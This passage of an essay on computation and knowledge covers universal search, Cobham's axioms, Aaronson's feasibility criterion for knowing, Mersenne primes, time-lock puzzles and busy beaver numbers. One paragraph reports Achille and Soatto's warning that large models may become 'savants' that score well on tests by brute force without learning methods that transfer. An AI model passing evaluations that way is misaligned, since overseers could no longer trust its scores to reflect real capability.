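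A checker can also exist but be too slow to help. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n-by-n grids of numbers. The school method takes about 2n^3 steps, and the faster method he uses for comparison takes about n^2.81 steps, multiplied by a large constant. He knew of no way to check a proposed product that was faster than this. Universal search may have to check a huge number of proposals, so it has no chance of beating a method that takes about as long as one check. (A randomised test by Rūsiņš Freivalds needs only about n^2 steps per check, with a small risk of accepting a wrong product, so the example depends on wanting a checker that never errs.)

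McCarthy noted a further limitation. Some problems have better and worse answers, and no reasonably quick way to decide whether we could improve on the one we have. We might then settle for searching for the best estimator of an output, but this is a different task.

### Searching for proofs as well

Hutter's own method needs no checker. We give it a program or a precise definition that determines the right answer to each question, and it looks for a faster program and a proof that it always gives the same answers. The method divides the computer's time among three processes.

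- The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. Whenever it finds a proof that some program is correct and never exceeds some limit on its running time, it adds the program and the limit to a list.
- The second also gets 10%. It calculates what each limit on the list amounts to for the question we have asked, and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
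- The third gets the remaining 80% and runs whichever program currently has the lowest limit. It runs it for 1 step, then starts again and runs it for 2, then 4, then 8, and switches to a better program when one becomes available.

If this method prints an answer, the answer is right, as long as the formal system doesn't prove falsehoods. Hutter shows that for any program with the required proof, and with a limit of t steps on the question at hand, his method takes at most

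5·t + d·(time needed to calculate t) + c

steps, where d and c depend on the program and its proof but not on the question. The 5 comes from the third process. The first run that is long enough takes at most 2t steps, and all the shorter runs before it take less than that again, which makes 4t. Since this process has only four-fifths of the computer's time, the total is 5t.

Levin's factor of 2^l multiplies the running time, so it makes every question slow to answer. Hutter moves most of the extra time into c, which is added once per question, however long the question is. But Hutter concedes that his constants are "tremendous". For a proof of L bits, c is about 40·2^(L+1)·L^2, up to another constant. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, or 125 characters of text, c is around 10^309.

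We saw that a few lines about last digits prove that "print 1" gives program A's output, so Hutter's method will find a proof of this if we run it for long enough. Meanwhile, it will also be running A, which does 10^100 multiplications on ever longer numbers, or about 10^199 steps on single digits. The method would find a proof before A finishes only if the proof were no longer than about 640 bits, or 80 characters. A formal proof that spells out every inference would almost certainly be longer. So the method would probably spend those 10^199 steps on a question that a person can answer in a minute or two.

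Hutter had to restrict himself to programs with proofs because of a theorem by Manuel Blum. Blum showed that some question families have no fastest program, because for any program there is another that is far faster on all but finitely many of the questions. The second program might need only the logarithm of the first one's steps, and a third then improves on the second by as much again. No method can be within a factor of 5 of every program in such a series. Hutter's method avoids this problem by ignoring every program that lacks a proof of correctness. Hutter adds that the series is incomputable, meaning that no procedure can generate the faster programs one after another.

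Blum's theorem matters less for someone who wants a single output, because the faster program may be slower on any finite number of questions, including theirs. Blum's examples also don't undermine Levin's theorem, because their answers don't have fast checkers.

### We may already have a fast method

In the satisfiability problem, we have a formula that combines yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not", and we want values that make it true. With 1,000 variables there are 2^1000 combinations, but we can check any one of them quickly. If P equals NP, some program finds values that make the formula true in polynomial time whenever they exist. If that program has length l, universal search takes at most 4·2^l times as long. Since 2^l doesn't grow with the formula, universal search also runs in polynomial time on every formula that has a solution.

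The same argument works for any other problem in NP, so universal search may already be a polynomial-time method for finding answers to all of them, whenever answers exist. A short program can carry it out, but we have no proof that it is fast. Fortnow notes that if a polynomial-time factoring method exists, universal search factors numbers in polynomial time "even if we don't know the original factoring algorithm".

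Anyone can write down universal search, but nobody knows whether it is fast. This is nearly the reverse of the situation with graphs made of string, where a fast method exists but nobody can write it down. If we started universal search on a difficult formula tonight, we wouldn't know whether to expect the answer tomorrow or after 2^10,000 steps, and we might still not know even if someone proved that P equals NP.

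The argument covers only formulas that have a solution. If a formula has none, universal search never stops. We could run a plain search through all the combinations alongside it to eventually get a "no", but this takes exponential time. To stop sooner, we would have to know the length of the unknown program and the polynomial that limits its running time. Trakhtenbrot mentions an open question raised by Juris Hartmanis about whether any method is optimal both for formulas that have a solution and for those that don't. Gödel's plan had to handle both kinds, since he wanted the mathematician to give up when the machine found nothing.

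Fortnow thinks that the constant makes the theorem "no more than a theoretical oddity" in most cases. This is fair if we want to factor numbers. The theorem matters more for a theory of knowledge, because it shows that we can have a correct and fast method, and be able to run it, without knowing how long an answer will take. Someone running such a method doesn't know B's output until the search ends. She knows it then because the answer has passed the checker, regardless of how she found it.

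### Making the program shorter

The only way to speed up universal search substantially is to reduce l. Solomonoff's 1979 notes describe a plan for this. His machine would solve a series of problems, each a little harder than the last, and give short names to the ideas that had worked. Each new solution would then be a short program written in terms of the earlier ones. If a solution needed only 10 more bits, the search would take about 1,000 times as long as running and testing that solution, which he considered acceptable.

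*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025), a paper on language models, turns this idea into a theorem. It assumes that a checker exists, as one does for formal proofs and for code with tests. A solver that tries everything will then eventually find the right answer without training, so training can only save time. The paper shows that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data and the solution share, measured by program length. For example, if past experience lets us write the 100-bit program from the table in 40 bits, the search becomes 2^60 times faster, and the limit drops from 1.6 × 10^17 years to about 51 days.

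Under the second, less intuitive theorem, the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the length of the shortest program for the process that produced the data. If a 50-bit program can generate the data, training can make the search at most 2^50 times faster, however much data there is. Training can therefore speed up a solver more when the data comes from a complicated process.

Achille and Soatto also warn that larger models may come to behave like "savants", which get their answers by brute force. With enough computing power and a checker, a model could do well on tests without having learned any method that carries over to new problems. They would therefore measure success per unit of time. For a single output, it hardly matters how the solver found it, since a checked factor of RSA-2048 is equally good either way, but the method does affect whether the solver could answer the next question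 in the family. The theorems describe the best possible solver and don't show how close any existing model comes to it.

When a candidate fails, universal search goes on to the next and uses very little information from the failure. McCarthy complained in 1956 that enumerative methods "have no concept of partial success", and thought it would be a great advantage to know when one was close. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) examines how much this knowledge helps in the search for a program that generates a given sequence. The search can use a score for each candidate, which measures how much of the sequence the candidate reproduces. Evolutionary methods work this way, and Levin's procedure belongs to the same class.

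What matters, he argues, is how many parts of the program have to change together before the score moves, which he calls the coupling width. In one of his examples, the program contains 40 unknown choices between 0 and 1. If the score stays flat until a whole block of choices is right, the average number of candidates that even the best search must try depends on the size of the block:

| Choices that must be right together | Average number of candidates |
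|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 8 | about 640 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 40 | about 550 billion |

The last row is unsurprising, since someone who hears only "wrong" after each guess at a 40-digit binary number should expect to try about half the possibilities. But in Silva's version of that case, the first number in the sequence encodes all 40 choices, so we can read off each one with a few arithmetic operations instead of guessing and checking the score.

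Silva also states a "conservation law", which says that each bit of structure we build into a search can at most halve the number of candidates left to try. In the abstract of the first version, from June 2026, Silva wrote that the structure and the remaining search together could never fall below the length of the program sought. In the version of 3 November, he claims only that the total is at least a fixed fraction of that length (0.995 in his main case), up to a small correction and under certain conditions. One condition is that the score records only whether a candidate reproduces the sequence exactly. Another is that a single program generates the sequence, and that describing it takes as many bits as picking one candidate out of the whole search space. The paper is a preprint, and the November version carries no notice of journal acceptance or peer review, so the proofs still need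 independent checking.

If the law holds, it sets a lower limit on searches of Levin's kind that nearly matches his upper limit, apart from the program's running time. A search can get below this lower limit if it uses more than the score, but Silva proves that his own technique for doing so misses almost all sequences of a certain general kind. He also shows that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes appears to be), every polynomial-time method must fail on almost all of some family of sequences, even though each sequence has a short, fast program.

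Silva also built a system that combines both kinds of search and tried it on 3,914 sequences. It found a program for 2,383 of them (61%), but many were duplicates. Of the 2,095 different sequences, it solved 606 (29%). One solved sequence was a chaotic series of 0s and 1s from a simple grid process called Rule 30. A program of 74.5 bits in Silva's code produces the sequence's first 500 terms. Levin's limit for a program of that length would be more than 10^25 steps.

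These results also depend on a weaker checker than the one for factors. Silva accepts a program if it is shorter than the data and correctly predicts some further terms withheld from the search. A program that passes is very unlikely to have done so by luck, but it could still get a later, unchecked term wrong.

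## Knowing as having a method that finishes in feasible time

Universal search or running B itself would eventually find B's output, but nobody concludes from this that we already know the number. Aaronson suggests that we don't know it because we lack a method that finishes in feasible time. His main example is a number that mathematicians do claim to know, although hardly anyone has looked through its digits.

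### The largest known prime and the one after it

In October 2024, the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS, 2024) announced that its volunteer Luke Durant had found a new record prime, p = 2^136,279,841 − 1. It has 41,024,320 digits and is still the record in 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Largest known prime number*.

Numbers of the form 2^k − 1 have their own primality test, which is much faster than any known test for general numbers. Suppose k is an odd prime. We start with 4, and in each round we square the current number, subtract 2, and keep the remainder after dividing by 2^k − 1. The number 2^k − 1 is prime exactly when the result after k − 2 rounds is 0. For 2^5 − 1 = 31, the three rounds give 14, 8 and 0, so 31 is prime. For p, the test takes about 136 million rounds.

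Aaronson thinks we can call a prime p known even if we can't print its digits. If someone proved that 2^k − 1 was prime for a k so large that no computer on Earth could store the digits, he doubts that most mathematicians would hesitate to call it a known prime. We also wouldn't call 2^(2^1000) an "unknown power of 2" just because the Sun will go cold before anyone can list its digits. Perhaps it is enough to have an expression that specifies exactly one number and a proof that this number is prime.

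But then anyone could break the record by defining p′ as the first prime larger than p, and nobody would accept that. The definition picks out exactly one number, because there are infinitely many primes. We can even write a program that is certain to find p′. Pafnuty Chebyshev proved in the nineteenth century that there is always a prime between N and 2N, so p′ is less than 2p, and we can state in advance a number of steps within which the search will end.

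Aaronson explains the difference by which algorithms we know. We know one that takes k and prints the digits of 2^k − 1 in a number of steps polynomial in the number of those digits. (In binary, p = 2^136,279,841 − 1 is a row of 136,279,841 ones, and fast programs can convert it to decimal.) We don't know a similarly efficient algorithm that provably prints the first prime after 2^k − 1.

His criterion measures the time against the length of the answer. If we measured it against the length of the question alone, p would count as unknown too, because k has only nine digits and just writing down the answer takes 41 million steps.

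### What a proof about gaps between primes would change

The obvious program for p′ tests p + 2, p + 4 and so on until it finds a prime. Each test takes polynomial time using the method that Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found in 2002, but we can't say how many tests the program will need. Primes near p are about 94 million apart on average, so the program would probably stop after tens or hundreds of millions of candidates. However, Chebyshev's theorem allows a gap almost as large as p.

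Harald Cramér conjectured in the 1930s that the gap between two consecutive n-digit primes never exceeds roughly n^2. For p, the bound is about 10^16. If the conjecture holds, the program would run polynomially many polynomial-time tests, so its total time would be polynomial. Aaronson accepts that a proof of the conjecture would therefore make p′ a known prime.

He adds in a footnote that even the Riemann hypothesis would give only a much weaker limit, of about the square root of p. When he wrote this, nobody had proved the hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof written for the proof-checking software Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The mathematician James Maynard, cited in International Business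 Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), says that no human fully understands the proof yet.

The proof barely helps us find p′, because it only lowers the limit on the gap from a number with 41 million digits to one with about 20.5 million digits, which is still too many candidates to search. The year's other news about gaps between primes doesn't help, because it concerns small gaps. Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) describes how mathematicians and AI systems reduced a long-standing bound from 246 to 186. Some gap of at most 186 therefore occurs infinitely often, but this doesn't limit how far we might have to search after p.

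If Cramér's conjecture is true, the search program is already fast, and proving the conjecture would show this without changing the program. On this criterion, then, knowledge requires both a fast method and a proof that the method is fast.

### Unbounded, infeasible and feasible

We can now grade methods by what we can say in advance about their running time:

| Question | Method | Limit we can state in advance | Grade |
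|---|---|---|---|
| Which even number is the first counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture? | Run C | None | Unbounded search |
| What is the smallest prime factor of RSA-2048? | Run B | About 10^308 divisions | Bounded but infeasible |
| What are the digits of p′? | Test p + 2, p + 4, ... | A number of tests with over 20 million digits | Bounded but infeasible |
| What is the last digit of 3^(10^100)? | Run A | 10^100 multiplications | Bounded but infeasible |
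| What is the last digit of 3^(10^100)? | Use the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1 | A few steps | Feasible |
| What are the digits of p? | Compute 2^k − 1 | A polynomial in the number of digits | Feasible |

The two rows for A show that the grade depends on the method, not the output. If someone published a fast factoring method, B's output would move to the last grade, even though the number would stay the same.

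Computability theory mainly studies whether a method finishes at all, while engineers often care whether it takes n steps or 2n. Aaronson treats the boundary between polynomial and exponential time as a middle ground. The difference between n and 2n depends too much on the details of technology, and the difference between finite and infinite leaves out things we care about, such as whether finding a solution is harder than checking one.

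### From one question to a family

These ideas are hard to apply to a single question, because every question has a program that just prints its answer instantly. Aaronson therefore asks which families of questions a person can answer. He starts with an example by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker.

If we ask someone whether 43 × 37 = 1591, she can confirm it quickly, perhaps by noticing that the product is (40 + 3) × (40 − 3), or 1600 − 9. If we ask her instead for the prime factors of 1591, she may have no idea. But Stalnaker points out that the two answers have the same content, which is that 43 and 37 are the primes whose product is 1591. He wanted to use people's ability to answer questions to work out what they know when nobody is asking. Here she can answer one question but perhaps not the other, so that ability doesn't settle whether she knows the prime factors of 1591.

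Aaronson replies that when we talk about knowing the answers, we mean knowing *how to* answer. Anyone who learned multiplication at school has a fast method for all questions of the form "is N = a × b?", such as "Is 1591 = 43 × 37?" No fast method is publicly known for questions of the form "what are the prime factors of N?", such as "What are the prime factors of 1591?" A person can therefore have a fast method for the first kind of question and lack one for the second without contradiction.

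The difference is slight for a number as small as 1591, because someone who tries the primes in order reaches 37 on the twelfth division. It grows with the length of the number, and for a 617-digit number it is the difference between an instant and longer than anyone can wait. We therefore learn more from the family of questions than from the single question.

Everyday speech gives the idea some support. "Do you know Spanish?" and "Do you know calculus?" ask whether a person can answer an open-ended range of questions, and Aaronson thinks we should add "in a reasonable amount of time". A person can have such knowledge without being able to state it. A typical four-year-old can't tell us that addition is commutative, but if we show her a stack of books and ask whether she could make it taller by reordering them, she probably won't make the mistake of thinking she could.

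### Cobham's axioms

Defining knowledge as having an efficient method may seem to raise the same problem as defining it in terms of facts. If someone who knows two facts also knows whatever follows from them, then by repeated use of this rule she knows every consequence of what she knows. Philosophers call this unrealistic property logical omniscience. A similar rule for methods says that someone who can compute two functions efficiently can also compute their sum efficiently. Does repeated use of such rules imply that she can compute anything?

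It won't, and the reason lies in work that Alan Cobham published in 1965. He wanted to define the efficiently computable functions without mentioning machines or running times, simply by listing what such functions should be like. In the version that Aaronson gives, the axioms are roughly these, with all functions taking and returning natural numbers:

- **Constants and finite tables.** A function is efficient if it always gives the same value, or if it gives 0 for all but finitely many inputs.
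- **Pairing.** If two functions are efficient, so is the function that returns both of their results, packed into one number.
- **Composition.** If two functions are efficient, so is the function that applies one and then the other.
- **Basic tools.** Addition and multiplication are efficient. So are counting a number's binary digits, reading or flipping one of them, and unpacking a pair. A further tool turns a number with n binary digits into one with about n^2.
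- **Bounded repetition.** Suppose a function is efficient and its result is never longer than its input. Then we may apply it over and over, about as many times as some number k has binary digits.

The smallest collection of functions that satisfies these axioms is exactly the collection computable in polynomial time. The function that stretches n digits to n^2 digits provides a suitable k for n^2 repetitions. Applying it twice gives about n^4 repetitions, and applying it more times gives enough for any polynomial.

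The axioms leave out exponentiation, since x^y can have exponentially many digits, and we can't recover it by repeating a simpler function. Squaring a number, for example, roughly doubles its length. Composing ten squarings gives an efficient function whose result is about 1,000 times as long as its input. But if the number of squarings could grow with the input, a 100-digit number squared 100 times would have more than 10^32 digits. When a reader of his blog asked why composition doesn't already permit this, Aaronson answered that we may use the composition axiom only a fixed number of times. If the number of repetitions depends on the input, we need the last axiom, and squaring doesn't meet that axiom's condition on length.

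The same point explains why the closure of these axioms falls short of omniscience, and it is behind Aaronson's slogan that we should "fight omniscience with infinity". If we apply the rules of logic without limit, we reach even a theorem whose proof has a trillion lines, because a trillion is a fixed number. But for a family of questions, one fixed recipe has to handle questions of every length, and we can't keep extending it as they get longer.

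He also gives an argument from counting. We can list all the recipes that the axioms allow, but there are too many functions on the natural numbers to fit into any such list, so almost all functions lie outside the closure. This is correct, but it doesn't show whether any function we care about lies outside, which takes results about particular functions. Perfect play in chess on an n × n board lies outside, because theorists have proved that no polynomial-time method exists for it. Factoring is probably outside too, but no one has proved it.

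Aaronson concedes that Cobham may seem to have assumed what he wanted to derive, because the n^2 tool and the condition about length seem designed to produce polynomials. In the 1990s Daniel Leivant, and also Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook, found purely logical definitions, without these devices, of the same collection of functions.

### Which family does a question belong to?

If we can freely choose which family of questions a question belongs to, we can choose whether a person counts as knowing its answer. For example, the question of whether 432,150 is composite (has divisors other than 1 and itself) belongs to the family "is N composite?", which people find very hard for large N. It also belongs to the family "is N composite, given that it ends in 0?", which is trivial.

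Aaronson answers that someone knows the answer to a question if she knows a fast method for *some* family of questions and recognises that this question belongs to it. So she knows that 432,150 is composite if she notices that it ends in 0, and perhaps not otherwise. Stalnaker's example of 1591 works the same way, because 1591 belongs to the family of numbers that are 9 less than a square. We can split such a number into two factors by adding 9, taking the square root, and then adding and subtracting 3. A person who notices that 1591 is 40^2 − 3^2 can read off the factors 43 and 37 at once.

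We can recognise that a question belongs to a family with a fast method and still not know the method. Consider the family "what are the prime factors of N, given that B's output divides N?" A fast method splits every N in this family into two factors by dividing it by one fixed prime. We know that RSA-2048 is in the family, but we don't know which prime to divide by, so we don't know the method. The reply therefore depends on our already understanding what it is to know a method, which Aaronson doesn't claim to have explained.

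### How anyone learns a new method

Cobham's collection of polynomial-time functions raises a related problem. If a person "knows" every function in the collection, what is left for her to learn? The function that determines whether a number is prime already belonged to the collection in 1965, but nobody knew this until 2002.

Someone can have the latent ability to compute a function, Aaronson replies, without knowing that she has it. She may not know a suitable algorithm. Or she may know one without knowing that it computes this function. Primality provides an example of both. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test that always gives the right answer if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. As Aaronson reminded one of his readers, theorists therefore knew long before 2002 that a polynomial-time test existed, on the assumption that the hypothesis held. They had an algorithm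 in their hands that may well have been exactly what they were looking for, and they couldn't say whether it was. (Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised hypothesis that this test relies on, according to International Business Times, but the Lean certificate covers only the classical one.)

So the axioms describe which methods can be built from simple ones, and we need a separate account of which of them a person has found and trusts. Aaronson concedes this but still counts it as progress, because it allows for two kinds of ignorance. We may be unable to factor a large number because we haven't discovered the fast method, or because there isn't one. An account on which we know all the logical consequences of what we know allows for neither.

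### Chess on an ordinary board

The proof that perfect chess is infeasible concerns boards of every size. On the usual 8 × 8 board, perfect play would take roughly 10^60 steps. Read literally, Cobham's axioms count this as feasible because the number is fixed. The first axiom even admits a finite table with the best move in every position. The axioms therefore don't explain why someone who knows the rules of chess does not know whether White can force a win.

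Aaronson treats this as the standard objection to every claim about how running time grows, since such claims don't determine the running time for any particular input length. His usual reply is that growth rates have rarely misled us in practice. On his blog, he adds that the theory of computability is open to the same objection. Turing's proof doesn't rule out a program that solves the halting problem for every program short enough to interest a human being.

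Theorists can sometimes prove a result for inputs of a definite length. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that, for one simple-looking logical language, a circuit that decides whether any statement of up to 610 symbols is true needs at least 10^125 components. Such a circuit wouldn't fit into the known universe even if each component were the size of a proton.

Nobody has a result like that for chess, but because the question is about one fixed board, counting the steps of the best method we have is enough to explain why we don't know who wins. The shortest method known to be right takes 10^60 steps, which is 10^42 seconds at a billion billion steps a second. A program that just prints "draw" is quicker, but we have no grounds for trusting it.

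Draughts is also played on a fixed board and has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. In 2007, after almost two decades of computing, Jonathan Schaeffer's team announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. We could not have inferred from any growth rate that solving draughts was feasible and solving chess was not.

### Polynomial but hopeless

A polynomial running time can also be far too long to be practical. Scientific American's *Record-Breaking Prime Number, 41 Million Digits Long, Blows Mathematicians’ Mind* reports the discovery of p and mentions that there are smaller primes nobody knows, because we have no efficient methods for checking them. The claim about methods is wrong by theorists' standard, since the 2002 test runs in polynomial time, but no known method is practical for testing an arbitrary number of 40 million digits.

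This matters for Aaronson's verdict on p′. If someone proved Cramér's conjecture, the search for p′ would be provably polynomial, but we would still have to prove that a 41-million-digit number is prime, without the special test that works for p. By 2025 the largest primes that mathematicians had confirmed with general methods had a little over 100,000 digits. In practice the work grows with about the fourth power of the number of digits, so a number 400 times as long needs about 25 billion times as much work.

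We can easily find the last digit of p. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, and 136,279,841 is one more than a multiple of 4, so 2^136,279,841 ends in 2 and p, which is one less, ends in 1. A long search with quicker but less certain tests might turn up a number that was almost certainly p′. But even with Cramér's conjecture proved, nobody could establish whether p′ ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so it seems strange to say that we would know the number. The criterion explains well why p′ is unknown today, but it is too generous as a sufficient condition. The natural remedy is to require a limit small enough for the people and machines that have to do the work.

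That remedy gives up some of the precision that made the criterion attractive, because what counts as small enough changes from one decade to the next. One of the open questions Aaronson lists for philosophers is why methods that take n^10000 steps are so rare in practice. He thinks that complexity theory has not come close to a satisfactory account of knowledge, and that it deals well only with the limiting case in which questions grow without bound. He compares this to physics, where black holes can help us think about gravity and entropy before we understand the general case.

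### The agent who never runs out of time

Other philosophers would leave time out entirely. *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers* counts anything as computable if the immortal and infallible person from our discussion of notation could compute it. Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels write that questions of feasibility are "simply not relevant" for this purpose.

Computability theorists have a good reason to ignore limits on time and storage. Everyone in the field calls the Ackermann function computable, even though its values soon become too large for the universe to hold. If storage space mattered, we could no longer call the function computable, and we would have to say where computability stops. Any particular limit on time or paper would be arbitrary. Without a limit, the notion is the same for everyone and doesn't change when somebody builds a faster machine.

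However, Shapiro and colleagues restrict the claim to the purpose of finding out what is computable at all. The idealisation suits that purpose because anything that is impossible for an ideal person with endless time and paper, such as deciding which programs halt, is also impossible for us. But the ideal person can factor RSA-2048, find p′ and work out who wins at chess, and we can't infer that we will ever do any of these things.

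The idealised notion separates unbounded searches from everything else, and it puts p and p′ in the same category. To explain why a bank can publish the product of two primes and keep the primes secret, we need a notion that separates feasible methods from infeasible ones. Shapiro and colleagues also mention the worry that agents with no limits cannot have beliefs about particular numbers.

Aaronson doesn't think running time matters for every question either. He says that the output of a machine that halts only after 2^(2^10000) steps is "as mathematically definite" as if it had halted after 10. He finds complexity theory unhelpful when we only want to know whether one fact determines another, however long the chain of reasoning between them. Both sides can therefore agree that p′ has a definite last digit. They disagree only if someone claims that the rest of us know that digit because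 the ideal person could find it.

### Must we know how long it will take?

The search program for p′ may already be fast, and so may universal search. If having a fast method were enough for knowing p′, we might know it now without being able to tell. Aaronson's criterion avoids this odd result by requiring a proof.

But we don't usually ask for a proof. Children know how to multiply without being told that the school method takes about n^2 steps. They have done many sums, all of which ended soon. A person who relies on a method needs some reason to expect it to finish in time, and experience can provide that reason. For p′, however, experience is weak evidence. Mathematicians have checked the gaps between primes of up to about 19 digits and found nothing that contradicts Cramér's conjecture, but p has 41 million digits.

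The time limit matters only before the method has finished, because someone who has checked an answer knows it however long the search took. Until then, someone who has no idea how long her search will take is not justified in saying "I can tell you the answer by lunchtime".

### Is being able to work it out the same as knowing it?

Even when we have a fast method and know that it is fast, we may not have used it yet. Does a person who can multiply know what 43 × 37 is before she has worked it out?

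Aaronson notes that people can be slow to recall facts they have come across and quick to work out facts they have never considered. Most people have come across the fact that 91 is composite, for example, but may need a while to remember it. Hardly anyone has ever thought about whether 83,190 is composite, but most people can tell that it is as soon as we ask. If people knew only what they had already thought of, hardly anyone would know that 83,190 is composite, and the same would be true of countless other facts that people can state without hesitation.

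On the other hand, if we ask someone what 43 × 37 is and she says "give me a moment", she seems to be saying she doesn't know yet. Until she has worked it out, she can't use the result in her next thought, and she might even make a bad bet about it.

The case of p looks different because, as Aaronson remarks, when we call it a known prime we mean that the mathematical community knows it. Nobody has memorised its digits, but anyone can get them quickly. Similarly, we say a town's telephone numbers are known when they are all in the directory, although no resident knows more than a few.

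For a single person, whether having a method counts as knowing the answer seems to depend on whether the delay matters for what she wants to do. A shopkeeper who needs ten seconds to add up a bill knows the total well enough for a customer who is still looking for his wallet. But if a bidder at an auction needs ten seconds to work out what her bid would cost her, and bidding closes in three, she doesn't know the cost in time.

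## Running the program or finding a shorter way

The obvious way to find out what a program prints is to run it. For program A, the cycle of last digits gave us a much shorter way. But Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that there is no general method for taking any program that runs for T steps and finding its output in far fewer than T.

### The time hierarchy theorem

Hartmanis and Stearns showed that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For example, some families of yes-or-no questions have a method that takes about n^2 steps on questions of length n, but none that takes only about n. Theorists call this the time hierarchy theorem because we can keep raising the limit on running time and solve new families.

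The proof is like Turing's proof about halting, with a clock added. We choose a time limit T that depends on the length of a program's text, such as 2^n steps for a text of n symbols. Then we ask about each program P: if P receives its own text as input, does it print 1 and halt within T steps? We can always find out by running P for T steps. Suppose that some program R always gives the right answer in half that time. We can then use R as part of a new program, D:

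1. D takes the text of a program P and runs R on it.
2. If R outputs "yes", D prints 0 and halts.
3. If R outputs "no", D prints 1 and halts.

Now we run D on its own text. R takes at most T/2 steps and D adds only a few more, so D halts within the limit. If D's text is so short that the extra steps matter, we can pad it with instructions that do nothing. If R outputs "yes", D prints 0, and if R outputs "no", D prints 1, so R is wrong either way.

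The same argument works against any R that leaves D enough time to finish. In 1966 F. C. Hennie and Stearns described a machine that can run any program for T steps in about T log T steps of its own. So no method for the whole family can be much faster than simply running the programs. When T is 2^n, the family provably has no polynomial-time method. No one has proved the same of factoring. The proof that perfect chess on an n × n board is infeasible also relies on this theorem.

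But the theorem doesn't rule out a shortcut for any particular program. Although R fails on D, we could add an exception to R that gives the right answer for D. The new version would fail on some other program, and we could add an exception for that one too. The shortcut for program A is therefore consistent with the theorem. The theorem also leaves open whether B has a shortcut that nobody has found.

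### Squaring a number 80 trillion times

Some cryptographers want a calculation that other people can't shorten, so that they can lock a message away for years. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) describes a method that Rivest designed with Adi Shamir and David Wagner. We multiply two primes to get a number n. Starting with 2, we square the current number in each round and keep the remainder after dividing by n. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so after t rounds we have the remainder of 2^(2^t) divided by n.

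For example, let n be 77 and t be 10. The ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16.

Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shorter route. Dividing 2^6 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, and so does dividing 2^10 by 11. Since 60 is a multiple of both 6 and 10, dividing 2^60 by 77 also leaves a remainder of 1. We can therefore subtract multiples of 60 from the exponent without changing the answer. The exponent is 2^10 = 1,024, which is 17 × 60 + 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16.

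For two primes p and q, the number that replaces 60 is (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone who found it without being told the primes could use it to factor n. It equals n − (p + q) + 1, so subtracting it from n + 1 gives the sum of the primes. With 77 and 60, the sum is 18, and the only two numbers with a sum of 18 and a product of 77 are 7 and 11.

The shortcut saves little work when n is 77, because the results of the squarings soon start repeating. It saves far more when n has about 600 digits, like RSA-2048, and t is 80 trillion. Someone who knows the primes can reduce the exponent with about 50 squarings, because t has only 47 binary digits. The reduced exponent has about 2,000 binary digits, so the last stage takes about 2,000 more squarings. A computer can do all of this in a fraction of a second.

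Rivest set a puzzle of this kind, LCS35, in April 1999, as MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated turning 35. He meant it to take about 35 years to solve. The laboratory also gave the architect Frank Gehry a time capsule to build into its new building. According to Wired's article *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*, the capsule was to stay shut for 35 years unless someone solved the puzzle first.

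Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle in April 2019. According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019), this took him three and a half years and roughly 80 trillion squarings. He used a single processor core, which must have averaged about 700,000 squarings a second. He finished only days ahead of a rival team. The last number unlocked a message that began "!!! Happy Birthday LCS !!!". A mistake anywhere in the calculation would almost certainly have produced gibberish.

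Rivest knew the primes, so he could have computed that number in a moment at any time in those twenty years. As far as we know, everyone else could get it only by doing the squarings.

A thousand computers wouldn't have solved Rivest's puzzle a thousand times sooner, because each squaring can't start until the previous one has finished. A faster processor does help, and the puzzle was solved 15 years earlier than expected.

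Nobody has proved that the squarings have to be done one after another. The cryptography blogger Schmeh (2019) qualifies the claim with "to the extent known". A fast factoring method would give everyone Rivest's shortcut, and there could be another shortcut that doesn't need the primes. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out either shortcut, because it guarantees that some families are slow but doesn't show that repeated squaring is one of them.

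### The fifth busy beaver number

The busy beaver problem covers every program of a given size. The programs are Turing machines, which work on an endless tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. A machine reads one cell at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each rule applies to one combination of state and symbol, and gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine halts when it reaches a combination that has no rule.

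Some machines with n states halt when started on a tape of zeros, and the longest time that any of these takes is S(n), the nth busy beaver number. If we know S(n), we can find out whether a given n-state machine halts on that tape by running it for that long. As we saw, no program can calculate S(n) for every n, so mathematicians have to work out the values one at a time.

The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had established the fourth value, predicted that nobody would ever prove that this was the fifth. A mostly amateur online group proved it in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how.

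Each machine has ten combinations of state and symbol, and each combination can have any of 20 rules or none, so there are 21^10 machines, or about 16.7 trillion. The group avoided checking most of them by filling in a rule only when a machine reached a step that required it. They started with a machine that had no rules and made a copy for each rule that could apply to its first step. They ran each copy until it reached another missing rule, then branched again. When they could prove that a machine would never halt, they left its other rules blank, because it would never reach them. They also skipped mirror images and machines that differed only in the names of their states. This left 181,385,789 machines.

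Nearly all the machines that halt do so quickly. For the rest, the group wrote *deciders*, programs that examine a machine for a limited time and then output "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown". Each decider can settle a large class of machines, though none can settle every machine.

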